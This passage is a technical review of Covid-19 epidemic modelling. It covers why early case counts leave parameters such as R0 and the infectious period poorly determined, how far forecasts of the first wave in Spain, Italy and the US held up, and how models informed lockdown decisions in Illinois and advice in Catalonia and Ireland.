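Dehning and colleagues found a line of pairs of β and γ that matched the German counts from 2 to 15 March equally well. To choose among them, they relied on their prior for γ, which had a median infectious period of eight days and put 95% of the probability between about 5 and 12 days. The prior for β was much wider, from 0.15 to 1.07 per day, and the counts narrowed the range to between 0.32 and 0.51.

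The German R0 of 3.4 therefore depends heavily on the eight-day figure, which the team took from Maier and Brockmann's work on China, where it was a fixed input to the model. The team's prior distribution for R0, set before it looked at any German data, had a median of 3.2.

A second version of the model in the same paper includes an incubation period and fits the counts about as well. Its cross-validation score is 782, against 787 for the main model, with a standard error of 17. But the priors in this version have a median β of 2 per day and a median γ of a third per day, which makes R0 about 6. Both versions give consistent results for the three change points, so the analysis of the German restrictions does not depend on knowing R0, although a forecast of an unchecked epidemic would.

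Other teams estimated γ from official recoveries and deaths. Fanelli and Piazza did this for Italy. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted Spanish data up to 29 March with an SIR model that lets susceptible people enter and leave confinement. They considered the separate figures for recoveries and deaths unreliable, so they added them together. The resulting values of R0 are far apart, but most of the disagreement disappears if all three fits keep their growth rates and use the German γ:

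| Fit | β per day | γ per day | Mean time to removal | Growth rate per day | R0 | R0 with γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Dehning and colleagues | 0.41 | 0.12 | 8 days | 0.29 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Italy, Fanelli and Piazza | 0.336 | 0.036 | 28 days | 0.30 | 9.4 | 3.5 |
| Spain, Castro and colleagues | 0.425 | 0.021 | 48 days | 0.40 | 20 | 4.4 |

The last column follows from R0 = 1 + g/γ, which is the SIR formula R0 = β/γ with β = g + γ. When γ is very small, R0 becomes very large.

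Official recovery counts make γ small because a recovery enters them late. Suppose officials close every case exactly τ days after confirming it. The number of cases closed so far is then the number confirmed τ days ago, which in a growing outbreak is only a fraction exp(−gτ) of today's total. An SIR fit estimates γ as the cases closed per day divided by the active cases, which gives

γ = g / (exp(gτ) − 1), and therefore R0 = exp(gτ)

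At the Italian growth rate, a delay of 7.5 days is enough to produce an R0 of 9.4. In Spain, where reported cases were growing faster, almost the same delay produces an R0 of 20. The delay can therefore be much shorter than the 28 or 48 days in the table. When cases double every two or three days, most active cases are only a few days old and hardly any are due to close. The SIR model assumes that the same share of active cases closes every day, so it can match so few closures only with a tiny γ.

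The error in R0 is large. At β = 0.336 per day, a patient who is infectious for exactly 7.5 days infects 2.5 others, while the fit implies 9.4. The error also affects estimates of how much confinement is needed. In Castro and colleagues' model, infections eventually decline only if the confined share of susceptible people exceeds 1 − 1/R0, which is 95% for an R0 of 20 and 77% for an R0 of 4.4.

### The infection rate and the size of the pool

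The SIRD model has a similar trade-off between the infection rate r and the susceptible pool S0, which affect early growth only through their product. Carletti and colleagues call this correlation "intrinsic" because it comes from the equations, so better data from the same phase would not remove it.

Setting S0, the initial number of susceptible people, to the whole population avoids having to estimate it, but *Epidemic evolution models to the test of Covid-19* calls a value of 60 million "not meaningful" for Italy. The paper finds that the number of infectious people in Italy grew exponentially for only about a week, then roughly as the cube of time. Growth would slow in this way if a small susceptible population were running out, but also if people met less often or laboratories fell behind with tests.

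Lega (2020), in *Parameter Estimation from ICC Curves*, offers a convenient way to see how much a bending curve can settle. The method plots new cases per day against cumulative cases C, which removes time from the problem. If nearly everyone in the pool is susceptible at the start, Lega's exact formula for the SIR model is approximately

new cases per day = g C − (g + γ/2) C²/S0

while C is small compared with S0. The plot starts as a straight line whose slope is g. The first sign of a bend determines only the combination (g + γ/2)/S0, so a higher γ and a larger pool can cancel out. With g at 0.28, making the pool 23% larger gives the model with γ = 0.25 the same initial bend as the model with γ = 0.10. A forecaster who knows the pool only to within a quarter therefore cannot use the bend to tell an R0 of 2.1 from one of 3.8.

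The final number of cases does not settle R0 either if the pool is unknown. Lega gives the relation

R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z

where z is the share of the pool infected by the end. Italy had about 240,000 confirmed cases in its first wave. In a pool of 250,000 this total implies an R0 of 3.4, in a pool of 300,000 it implies 2.0, and in a pool of 60 million it implies a value barely above 1.

### What perfect data would determine

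This is a problem of practical identifiability. It disappears with perfect data, because the SIR model is structurally identifiable. Lega proves that an exact record of cumulative cases determines β, γ, the starting values and the size of the pool. If officials report a constant fraction ρ of infections, the record gives ρ S0 instead of S0, but the same β and γ. The proof depends on exact comparison of curves, including differences as small as the one between 0.276 and 0.277, which real counts would hide.

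In models with more classes, even perfect data may not determine the parameters. Massonis, Banga and Villaverde (2020), in *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, collected 36 models, including SIR-X and SIDARTHE, from 29 articles. They analysed 255 versions, which vary in the classes officials are assumed to count and the parameters that can change over time. For each version, they checked whether the observed quantities determine the parameters and whether they determine the sizes of the unobserved classes, a property called observability.

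Their test treats each unknown parameter as an extra variable of the model, with a rate of change of zero. They differentiate the observed quantity repeatedly and build a matrix of how strongly each resulting expression responds to each unknown. If the rank of the matrix (its number of independent columns) equals the number of unknowns, the data can distinguish the true values from any others close to them.

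In the exponential phase of the SIR model, for example, β and γ cannot be determined separately from the number of infected people. That number is I(0) exp((β − γ)t), and every derivative of it contains β and γ only as the difference β − γ. Raising β therefore has exactly the opposite effect to raising γ in every row of the matrix, so the two columns are not independent, and taking further derivatives does not help.

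Massonis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed the wide variation between forecasts for Wuhan to non-identifiable parameters. They also warn that using such models to plan restrictions could lead to "bad or even dangerous" strategies. However, the test covers only neighbouring values, so a model can pass even if a set of parameters far from the true one gives identical data.

### Swapping the latent and infectious periods

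The SEIR model has this problem. Chen, Rapti and colleagues (2024), in *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models*, assume that the observer sees the number of infectious people, I, without error. They eliminate the other classes and get a single equation for I, in which σ and γ appear only as their sum and their product. Exchanging the two rates changes neither the sum nor the product, so the data cannot show whether people are latent for three days and infectious for ten, or the reverse.

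The starting values must change along with the rates. In Chen and colleagues' example, the population is 9,039, of whom 8,485 are susceptible. Swapping the rates requires 28,283 susceptible people and minus 21,077 people in the removed class. Anyone who looked at all the starting values would reject this solution, but fitting only the curve of infectious people gives no grounds for rejecting it.

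Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen (2026), in *Comprehensive identifiability analysis and reliable parameter estimation for an SEIR model*, tested how often a standard search algorithm reaches the wrong solution. They generated 50 days of exact data from a model with σ = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, then ran the search from a million starting guesses for the two rates. About 80% of the runs ended with the rates swapped, including many that started close to the correct values.

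The 80% figure is specific to this set-up, in which every run started with a susceptible class 1.4 times the size of the whole population, a value no careful modeller would choose. But the authors warn that restricting the search to realistic values may not solve the problem, because the algorithm tends to stop at the edge of the permitted range. It may then return equal values for σ and γ, for instance.

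The swap also changes R0, which in this example, where β is 0.2, is 2 with the correct γ and 0.67 with the wrong one. The effective reproduction number, which is R0 multiplied by the susceptible share, is 1.4 in both cases because the wrong solution has three times as many susceptible people. Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen prove that infection data determine the effective reproduction number even when the reporting fraction is constant but unknown. A fit can therefore show correctly whether infections are rising even if its value for R0 is wrong.

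### Adding noise

Real counts also contain errors. Chen and colleagues added 5% random noise to the infectious curve from their SEIR model and tried to recover σ with four standard methods, including least squares and Bayesian sampling. They fixed the initial number of susceptible people at its true value, which removes the swapped solution.

Results improved once the data included the peak. With 20 days of data, which ended before the peak, two of the methods forecast both the infectious and the exposed classes well, although the true value of σ lay outside the middle half of their estimates. With 30 days of data, all four methods gave acceptable results, and least squares improved greatly.

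Chen and colleagues then replaced the exact number of susceptible people with a range of 5,000 to 9,000. This range still excludes the swapped solution, so perfect data would determine every parameter. With noisy data, however, the middle half of each method's estimates did not include the true σ, even with 30 days of data. The infectious curve changes so little with the initial number of susceptible people that 5% noise hides the effect. The forecasts hardly changed, because different combinations of parameters gave nearly the same curves. They conclude that structural identifiability is of little value when the data are very noisy.

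### People missing from the counts

A model can forecast the number of counted cases well and still give a poor estimate of the number of people who go uncounted, such as carriers without symptoms. *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models* (Gallo, Frasca and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to measure the uncertainty in both numbers.

Their method starts from one solution of a model and finds the combination of small parameter changes that alters the measured curves least, since this is the error most likely to go unnoticed in a fit. The smaller that alteration, the less well the data determine the parameters. A second number gives the effect of the same combination on the hidden curves. A third gives the largest effect any combination can have on the hidden curves, relative to its effect on the measured ones.

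They applied this to a model with four classes: susceptible people, infectious people with symptoms, infectious people without symptoms, and recovered people. Officials count those with symptoms and those who have recovered. Depending on the parameter values, the authors found four regimes:

| Parameters | Hidden curves | Number of unknowns | Change in measured curves | Change in hidden curves | Largest hidden-to-measured ratio |
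|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly determined | Well determined | 9 | 0.0096 | 0.012 | 34 |
| Well determined | Well determined | 5 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.2 |
| Poorly determined | Poorly determined | 9 | 0.013 | 0.36 | 29 |
| Well determined | Poorly determined | 5 | 0.091 | 1.4 | 15 |

The parameters are well determined only in the two cases with five unknowns. The first regime is also less safe than its label suggests. The combination of parameter changes that is hardest to see in the data barely affects its hidden curves, but another combination changes them 34 times as much as it changes the measured curves, the highest ratio of the four.

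How well the data determine the parameters also depends on the disease. In the study's tests, with other parameters held fixed, the data determined them best when 51% of infected people showed no symptoms at first and worst when 86% did. A modeller facing a new virus does not know this share in advance. The test conditions were also favourable, because the data covered the whole outbreak and officials were assumed to eventually count everyone who recovers, including people who never had symptoms.

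Gallo and colleagues then fitted a more realistic model with nine classes, a variant of SIDARTHE, to Italian data. The Civil Protection Department's figures covered four of the classes: people isolated at home, hospital patients, detected recoveries and deaths. The other five were hidden. By allowing different ranges for the parameters, they obtained two fits that matched the official data equally well.

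The official data could not show which of two model fits described Italy. In one fit, 12% of newly infectious people had no symptoms, and the number of undetected carriers without symptoms stayed close to zero throughout the outbreak. In the other, the share was 45% and the number of such carriers peaked at 25,343 on day 26. A government that believed the first fit could concentrate on finding people with symptoms, but if the second was right, that policy would miss a large source of infection. The authors still consider such models useful for comparing scenarios.

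### Remedies and their costs

The most common remedy is to take some values from clinical studies and fit only the rest. Gallo and colleagues prove that fixing a parameter at its known value never makes the others harder to determine. But if the value is wrong, the error passes into the other estimates. With a growth rate of 0.28 a day, the SIR model gives an R0 of 2.7 for an infectious period of six days and 3.8 for ten days. The early curve looks the same either way, so the fit does not reveal the error.

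The infectious period also depends on more than the course of the disease. In Dehning and colleagues' model, people leave the infected class when they recover or isolate, so γ, the rate at which they leave, depends on how quickly a country finds its patients. A value measured in one country, or early in an outbreak, may not apply elsewhere or later.

It is more honest to use an informative prior, which gives a plausible range and carries the uncertainty into the result, but the centre of the resulting interval still depends on the prior. Dehning and colleagues tested wider priors for the reporting delay and for the timing and length of the changes in β, but they did not list such a test for γ, which depended most on its prior.

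Extra data can help without adding assumptions of this kind. Gallo and colleagues prove that measuring one more class never makes the parameters harder to determine and never increases the largest possible error in the hidden classes relative to the measured ones. For example, testing a random sample of Italians for the virus could have shown which of the two nine-class fits was closer to the truth.

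Deaths are less helpful early on. Carletti and colleagues' equation for deaths has three adjustable quantities instead of the full SIRD model's four parameters, which reduces over-fitting. But while deaths are few, the equation becomes dD/dt = (β − γ) D, so early deaths, like early cases, determine only the growth rate β − γ. After the curve bends, modellers can use deaths to estimate β and γ separately, but the estimated size of the pool still depends on the share of infected people who die. Carletti and colleagues' margin of error for this share makes the pool's size uncertain by a factor of 2.4.

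Antibody surveys measure how many people have been infected, so they can determine the reporting fraction. The Spanish survey did so only after the first wave had peaked. Even an earlier survey could not have determined how long people stay infectious, so estimating β and γ would still have required other data.

Modellers can also use fewer compartments, which leaves fewer parameters to estimate. Chen and colleagues analysed a model with compartments for exposed people, carriers without symptoms, hospital patients and deaths, using only the death count as data. Even perfect death counts would determine only one of the model's nine rates, the recovery rate of people without symptoms. *The Ockham's razor applied to COVID-19 model fitting French data* uses only two parameters and recommends checking simple models against data from several regions.

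A simpler model gives narrower error bars partly because it leaves possibilities out. A model without an exposed class, for example, cannot show how strongly R0 depends on the latent period.

Campillo-Funollet and Van Yperen keep the SEIR model but rewrite it so that they estimate only what the data can determine. They fit the sum and product of σ and γ instead of the two separate values, and they divide the numbers of susceptible and infected people by γ. With these changes, every starting guess in the earlier test led to the same solution. When they fitted all six unknowns, just under 80% of the searches succeeded, whereas the original equations rarely gave a solution. Giving the algorithm exact formulas for how the curve responds to each unknown raised the success rate to about 90%.

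These figures come from data without noise, so they show that the search works better, not that early case counts contain more information. The method also recovers the values of σ and γ without showing which is which. A modeller still needs observations of patients to tell the latent period from the infectious period.

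## How far ahead the epidemic could be forecast

Early case counts cannot determine some of a model's parameters. These parameters have little effect on a forecast for next week but can completely change a forecast for the summer. In 2020 Spanish researchers argued that, even with perfect data, nobody could know when the first wave would peak until it did. Later studies compared forecasts, including millions that modellers had submitted in advance, with what happened.

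### People who enter and leave confinement

Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic*, added one class to the SIR model. The new class, C, holds susceptible people who are confined at home and cannot catch the virus. Free susceptible people enter it at a rate q. They leave it at a rate p, because they have essential jobs or stop following the rules:

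dS/dt = −β S I / N − q S + p C

dC/dt = q S − p C

dI/dt = β S I / N − γ I

As long as few people have been infected, q and p alone determine how many susceptible people are free. Their share of the population t days after confinement begins is

s(t) = p/(p + q) + q/(p + q) × exp(−(p + q) t)

This share starts at 1 and falls towards p/(p + q). Infections grow at the rate β s(t) − γ, so the growth rate also falls, from β − γ to β p/(p + q) − γ. The final rate is negative only if

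R0 × p/(p + q) < 1

If the confinement meets this condition, infections peak and decline. Otherwise, growth slows for a few weeks and then continues exponentially at a lower rate until the epidemic runs out of susceptible people.

On a logarithmic plot, the case curve bends in both situations because the free share s(t) falls in both, so the bend does not show whether the measures are strong enough. In the table below, epidemic A has the median values that Castro and colleagues estimated for Spain, with β = 0.425 and γ = 0.021 per day. Epidemic B is an invented variant with the same β and γ.

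| | Epidemic A | Epidemic B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of entering confinement, q | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| Rate of leaving confinement, p | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| R0 × p/(p + q) | 2.05 | 0.33 |
| Growth rate at the start | 0.404 | 0.404 |
| Growth rate on day 18 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| Final growth rate | 0.022 | −0.014 |
| Peak due to confinement | none | day 56 |

For the first 18 days, the numbers of infected people in A and B differ by at most about 2%. A month after that, A has 1.8 times as many as B, after two months 4.6 times, and after three months 13 times. The epidemics separate so late because they differ mainly in p, the rate at which people leave confinement, and this rate has little effect until most of the population is confined.

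### The forecast for Spain

Spain closed its schools and universities on 11 March 2020 and imposed a strict lockdown on 14 March. Castro and colleagues took 11 March as the start of confinement and fitted the model to active cases, recoveries and deaths up to 29 March. Like the Göttingen group's Bayesian analysis, the fit gave many possible futures.

The model matched the past well, but the 95% range of its forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The measures then in force produced a peak in only 26% of the projected futures. Forecasts for individual regions varied most where the epidemic had started early and was close to the threshold. In several other regions, the first lockdown had almost no chance of succeeding.

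On 30 March the government closed all non-essential businesses for two weeks, and active cases peaked around 18 April. The researchers thought their forecast justified the stricter measures, which may have helped bring about the peak. But the peak can't be used to test the 26% figure, because that figure applied to measures that were in force for only one more day. According to the final version of the mobility model of Spain described earlier, the first lockdown would probably have been enough.

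The end of the epidemic was not much easier to forecast after the peak. When the researchers refitted the model with data up to 18 April and up to 9 May, the counts departed from the most likely forecast after about two weeks. Their estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000, or about two per 100,000 inhabitants, spanned about three months around the end of October. By then Spain was in a second wave, which the model cannot produce with constant rates.

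### A test with error-free data

To test whether poor data caused the forecasts to diverge, Castro and colleagues generated an artificial epidemic with the values of epidemic A and fitted the model to its growth phase. The forecasts still diverged, even though the data were complete and noise-free. The researchers concluded that better data are necessary but not sufficient.

The test also gave a more encouraging result. Confinement fails in epidemic A, and 97% of the forecasts from the artificial data correctly showed this, whereas the forecasts from the real data were split 74 to 26. Clean data therefore made it much easier to forecast whether the measures would work, which was the most important question, though the number of cases months ahead stayed uncertain.

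Some of the remaining uncertainty probably came from the method. The fit assumes that counts scatter randomly around the curve, and its prior keeps the estimated scatter from shrinking to zero. If the test used the same prior as the Spanish fit, the assumed scatter for about 30 daily counts would be about 2.6%, even if the curve passed exactly through every point. That is enough to hide the difference between epidemics A and B. If the counts were exact and the fit treated them as exact, they would determine the final growth rate. The test therefore shows that a small error is enough to spoil a long forecast, which is a problem of practical identifiability.

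Castro and colleagues also found that adding more days of data did not always narrow the forecasts. But Manrubia, who co-wrote the Spanish study, reports in *The Uncertain Future in How a Virus Spreads* that the range of possible futures in a model of Illinois became much smaller as the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov and their colleagues used more data on deaths and intensive care.

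### Weather forecasts and chaos

Castro and colleagues compare epidemics to the weather. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz traced the weather's unpredictability to chaos. Forecasters now give a probability of rain, which is usually enough for people to plan a weekend. The researchers want epidemic forecasts to give probabilities too.

They also point out that epidemics of this kind are not chaotic. In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially even if the equations and parameters are exactly right. In the early phase of the SIR model, a forecaster who underestimates today's infections by 10% will also underestimate next month's by 10%. An error in the growth rate matters far more. If the estimated rate is too high by δ per day, the forecast after t days is too high by a factor of exp(δ t). With δ = 0.02, the forecast is 22% too high after 10 days,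 82% too high after 30 days and 3.3 times the true value after 60.

Better data can extend an epidemic forecast further than a weather forecast. If the estimated growth rate is off by 0.02 per day, the forecast stays within a factor of two of the true value for 35 days, and halving that error extends this to 70 days. In a chaotic system such as the weather, each halving of the initial error adds only the same fixed amount of time to the forecast.

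This advantage lasts only as long as the growth rate stays constant, and people can change it at any time. The Illinois researchers' predictions of the virus's spread at their university failed when students who had tested positive went to parties and classes instead of isolating, Manrubia writes. Astronomers can predict the motion of the planets a thousand years ahead and meteorologists can predict the weather about a week ahead, but she considers it an open question how far ahead pandemics can be predicted.

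Chance also limits forecasts, especially in small outbreaks. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, which predates Covid-19, calculates the final size of an outbreak that is already under control. Even when both the removal rate and the transmission rate are known exactly, the standard deviation of the size exceeds its average unless the removal rate is at least 2.41 times the transmission rate, so that each infected person infects fewer than 0.41 others. This result is for an outbreak that starts with one case. The relative uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of initial cases, so with 10,000 it is a hundred times smaller, and chance of this kind cannot explain the uncertainty in Spain at the end of March.

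### How much depends on the model?

The date of the peak is very uncertain only near the threshold. In the confinement model, the peak comes

ln(β q / (γ (p + q) − β p)) / (p + q)

days after confinement begins. With q at 0.06 and the Spanish values of β and γ, it comes on day 50 if nobody leaves confinement, and on day 56 if p is 0.001. It moves to day 65 for a p of 0.002 and to day 100 for 0.003. Above about 0.0031 there is no peak. A country whose lockdown is much stricter than necessary therefore has a fairly predictable peak.

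China was probably in this position, which would help explain why Maier and Brockmann's forecasts there were only 4% and 7% too low. But SIR-X could not have predicted a failure, because nobody in the model leaves containment. Castro and colleagues note that growth curves have the same limitation. Such models give narrower forecasts partly because they exclude the possibility that a lockdown slows an epidemic without stopping it.

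The 26% also depends on the priors. Castro and colleagues gave p and q the same flat prior, from 0 to 5 per day, but this is not neutral about whether confinement will work. For a given R0, it implies a probability of success of 1/(2(R0 − 1)) before any data on the lockdown, which is 2.6% at the fitted R0 of 20. The data raised the probability considerably, but a prior that favoured strict compliance would presumably have raised it further. The researchers tried other priors, which they considered less realistic, and found the forecasts less consistent.

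The low removal rate probably affected the result too. Infections in the model cannot fall faster than γ, which here is 2.1% a day because officials recorded recoveries late. The final growth rate could therefore be far above zero but only slightly below it. With the German γ of 12% a day, infections could have fallen much faster, and the chance of success would probably have been higher.

Finally, the model has no delay between infection and report. If the delay was about 11 days, as in Germany, the cases reported by 29 March came from infections up to about 18 March, only four days into the strict lockdown. In that case, most of the lockdown's effect was not yet in the data, and no model could have estimated it from them.

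These objections weaken the 26% figure much more than the warning about the bending curve, which requires only a threshold and a gradual fall in contacts. The difficulty also arises with other diseases. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, found that simple models could hardly predict the turning point. Their forecasts of the final size became stable once the data extended slightly beyond that point.

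### Short forecasts and probabilities

The Spanish result did not surprise specialists in infectious disease. In Physics World's *Public should be informed of uncertainties in model predictions of COVID-19 spread*, Samir Bhatt of Imperial College London said that the unpredictability was not new but was valuable to point out. David Dowdy of Johns Hopkins University thought that no Covid-19 model should forecast more than a few weeks ahead.

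Neither of them wanted modellers to stop forecasting, and nor did Castro and colleagues, who accept that forecasts are reliable over a short period. Over longer periods, a probability can still help with a decision. A government that believes its lockdown has a 74% chance of failing has good reason to tighten it, even if nobody can predict the date of the peak.

A probability is useful only if it is about right. If a model gives a 95% range for next week's cases, about 95 out of 100 such ranges should contain the number that officials later report. Checking this takes many forecasts, so it can't be done with a single epidemic.

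### Thirteen models of Italy's first wave

Sciannameo, Azzolina and colleagues (2023), in *Fitting Early Phases of the COVID-19 Outbreak*, compared 13 types of model that researchers had used in the first wave. The models included SIR and SIRD models, the logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves, ARIMA, a Bayesian time-series model and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up smooth curves. They fitted each type to Italian data, using the first 20 days from 24 February, then the first 30, and so on up to all 98 days. They ran each fitted model to 31 May, so the longest forecast covered 78 days.

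One study measured the average error of several models' forecasts, both in cases and in per cent. The GAM, ARIMA and Bayesian models did best for new cases. The compartmental models did badly early on, especially in the first 30 days, and the average error for total cases was above 40,000 in several of the fits. The logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves had errors of more than 100% for daily cases in the last 20 days of the series. The study advises caution with early forecasts of the peak, which "will most likely yield the wrong results".

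That warning is more convincing than the ranking. The comparison has no simple benchmark, such as assuming tomorrow's count will equal today's, so it does not show whether even the best models improved on one. It also seems to mix the fit to past data with the forecast. For the first 20 days, the paper reports an average error of fewer than ten cases for one growth curve. Italy's total rose by more than 190,000 cases between then and the end of May, so such a small error can only describe the fit. A GAM is flexible enough to follow almost any past curve, which gives it an advantage in this kind of test. The abstract recommends exponential models for total cases, although the results describe these models' estimates as "out of control" for the entire period.

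### Millions of forecasts for the United States

Forecasts submitted in advance give a fairer test. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Research groups sent it weekly forecasts in a standard format, and the hub combined them into an ensemble forecast, usually by taking the median.

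Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million of these forecasts from 24 teams, covering July 2020 to December 2021. The forecasts gave weekly cases one to four weeks ahead for counties, states and the country. The benchmark model's central forecast was always the most recent week's count, with uncertainty based on how much the counts had changed in the past.

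The forecasts were judged by the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges but penalises a range that misses the outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives a 95% range of 8,000 to 12,000 cases, and officials report 13,000. The score for this range is its width, 4,000, plus 40 times the 1,000 cases by which it missed, or 44,000 in total. A wider range of 5,000 to 15,000 would have scored 10,000. The full score combines several such ranges with the error of the central forecast.

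Of 22 models, 11 beat the benchmark for the whole country and only seven beat it for the states. Lopez and colleagues state in their abstract that most case forecasts outperformed the benchmark, but these counts don't support that well. Most models were also overconfident. Some 95% ranges contained the reported number only 23% of the time, and no model's 50% ranges contained it more than 36% of the time.

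The best-scoring model combined three machine-learning models, with weights its makers adjusted by hand every week. But its forecasts ended in June 2021, before the difficult Delta and Omicron waves. The Hub's ensemble ranked second and did at least as well as the benchmark in every state.

Forecasts were worst when case numbers were changing quickly. As the winter wave began in November 2020, the ensemble's 95% ranges for the following week contained the reported number in fewer than half of the states and territories. After similar failures in later waves, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, the reported numbers fell outside the 95% range in most places, even one week ahead.

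Deaths were easier to forecast because reported cases rise and fall before deaths do. A study of 27 models found that the ensemble was consistently the most accurate at forecasting deaths, according to UMass Amherst. The ensemble's error was twice as large four weeks ahead as one week ahead. Among the models that forecast further ahead, the error at 20 weeks was five to six times the error at one week.

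### Longer forecasts and human behaviour

Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, challenged the claim that long forecasts are bound to fail, citing Castro and colleagues as an example of that claim. They examined 490,210 forecasts of weekly US deaths from 61 models in the Hub, up to 20 weeks ahead. On average, accuracy fell by 8% for each extra week. Statistical models and ensembles did better than ordinary compartmental models up to about four or five weeks ahead, and the compartmental models did better beyond that. The best compartmental models reset their numbers of exposed and infected people to match the latest data before each forecast.

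They then built an SEIR model in which people respond to danger. With f for the recent death rate as people perceive it, the transmission rate is

β = β₀ w / (1 + α f)^k

where w represents the effect of the weather, and α and k determine how strongly people react. When deaths rise, people and governments become more cautious and β falls. When deaths fall, caution fades and β rises again, so the model can produce several waves.

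Beyond five weeks, this model was the second most accurate of those compared, and it beat a forecast of constant deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. Without the response to deaths, it did worse than most of the models in the Hub. But its authors built it after the events and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped them. Their data also end before the Delta wave. Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani note in *Comparative Evaluation of Behavioral-Epidemic Models Using COVID-19 Data* that modellers have often failed to calibrate models of this kind to real data. They compare three such models on the first wave in nine places.

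Rahmandad and colleagues show that a forecast of deaths months ahead can be better than a simple guess. In the Spanish study, Castro and colleagues deny that anyone can predict exactly when an epidemic will peak or end. The two results conflict less directly than they seem to, because a forecast can be informative on average without giving exact dates.

This kind of response helps to explain why very simple forecasts did so well. It keeps the reproduction number near 1, so it is reasonable to forecast no change, and Rahmandad and colleagues found that such a forecast beat many of the Hub's models. The response might also account for the straight-line growth of May 2020. Models that leave it out tend to predict too much growth. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that some transmission models substantially overestimated the spread even within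 the first four weeks.

*Model Complexity and Accuracy* (Small and Bickel, 2022) compared forecasts submitted to the CDC with those of a two-equation model specified by simple linear regression. This model was about as accurate as highly publicised, far more detailed models built by large teams, and its stated probabilities were among the most reliable.

In Castro and colleagues' model, case numbers change slowly near the epidemic threshold, but the date of a turning point is hardest to predict there. If behaviour keeps the reproduction number near 1, it keeps the epidemic near that threshold. The US case forecasts fit this pattern, since Lopez and colleagues found that models predicted a rise most often for weeks when cases were actually peaking.

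## How the models were used

Forecasts of a distant peak were unreliable, but many decisions do not depend on its date. In 2020 governments and hospitals used models to compare possible measures, plan for patients, judge measures already in force and explain the outbreak to the public. In a few places, physicists and applied mathematicians did this work for officials who had asked for it or later credited it.

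### An early or a late lockdown

The evidence of influence is strongest in Illinois. *Physicists Rise to the Challenge* (Chen, 2020) describes the work of Nigel Goldenfeld and Sergei Maslov, two physicists at the state university who had never advised policymakers before. On the evening of 10 March 2020, when Illinois had 19 confirmed cases, they built an SEIR model of the university's home towns to see what would happen when students returned from spring break. The model showed a huge wave of infections, and they contacted the provost that night. The next day the university announced that teaching would move online after the break. It also passed their work on to the governor's office, which invited them to a meeting on 13 March.

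Goldenfeld and Maslov calculated how locking down earlier or later would affect the state as a whole. They assumed that a lockdown would cut transmission by some factor, rather than modelling particular measures such as closing schools. Goldenfeld reasoned that errors in the public data would affect both scenarios alike and largely cancel in the comparison.

This works for an undercount of infections, but not for an error in the growth rate. Wong, Weiner and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Modeling COVID-19 dynamics in Illinois under non-pharmaceutical interventions* that cases doubled about every 2.3 days in mid-March. At that rate, a week's delay would multiply infections by about eight. If cases doubled every four days, the factor would be 3.4.

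At the meeting, officials were more concerned with the shortage of tests and nearly missed the message. But a few days later David Ansell, a doctor at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, contacted Goldenfeld and helped the physicists count the patients in the city's intensive care units. Maslov and Goldenfeld (2020) used these figures in *Window of Opportunity for Mitigation to Prevent Overflow of ICU capacity* to estimate that demand would probably be ten times capacity, and that a lockdown before 1 April could prevent this. Twice as many patients at the start would bring the deadline forward by only one doubling time, or 2.3 days.

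They sent the results to the governor's office on 18 March, with a strongly worded memo from Ansell. Governor J. B. Pritzker had already ordered schools, bars and restaurants to close. On 20 March he announced a stay-at-home order and acknowledged the "mathematicians and modelers" who had advised him. In Capitol News Illinois' *Pritzker reflects on three years of pandemic*, he recalled the university's projection of 40,000 deaths in the Chicago area within about four months if the state did nothing. He still kept a copy of the report in his office.

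According to *67 days to lockdown*, an oral history in Chicago magazine, Chicago officials in early March used models from Argonne National Laboratory and other groups, which also showed the effects of various shutdowns. In the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Nigel Goldenfeld Interview, Part 2* (2022), Goldenfeld said that he and Maslov were the only group to alert the governor, and that no epidemiologist had done this kind of analysis before. He may be right about the governor, since the Argonne work went to the city, but his second claim is hard to accept given the Argonne models.

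In Catalonia, modellers compared scenarios for the regional election planned for 14 February 2021. El Periódico's *Els sentinelles de la COVID* (2021) attributes their report to the Barcelona physicists who forecast cases with the Gompertz curve. The Catalan government published the report in January and relied on it when asking to postpone the vote, but the region's high court refused. The government might have wanted a postponement even without the report.

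### Ireland's scenarios

Ireland set up the Irish Epidemiological Modelling Advisory Group in March 2020 to advise its Chief Medical Officer and National Public Health Emergency Team. *Calibrating COVID-19 susceptible-exposed-infected-removed models with time-varying effective contact rates* (Gleeson, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) describes the group's main population model, an SEIR model with nine classes. In the model, exposed people either never develop symptoms or pass through a short infectious stage before symptoms appear. People with symptoms then isolate without a test, take a test, or carry on as before. The number of people who receive a positive result each day is the model's figure for new confirmed cases.

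The transmission rate β can change every day. Dehning and colleagues had allowed it to change in Germany only around a few dates, but the Irish group calculated it directly from the case counts by solving the equations backwards. The SIR model offers a simpler example. Suppose n is the number of new infections per day:

1. Subtracting all infections so far from the population gives S.
2. Solving dI/dt = n − γ I gives I.
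3. Since n = β S I / N, the transmission rate is β = N n / (S I).

The Irish model has more stages between infection and a positive test, so the calculation has to work back through them. If a result takes T days on average and g(t) people test positive per day, then T g(t) people are waiting for a result. The algorithm uses this number and its rate of change to find how many people are about to develop symptoms, then how many have been exposed, and finally how many are newly infected.

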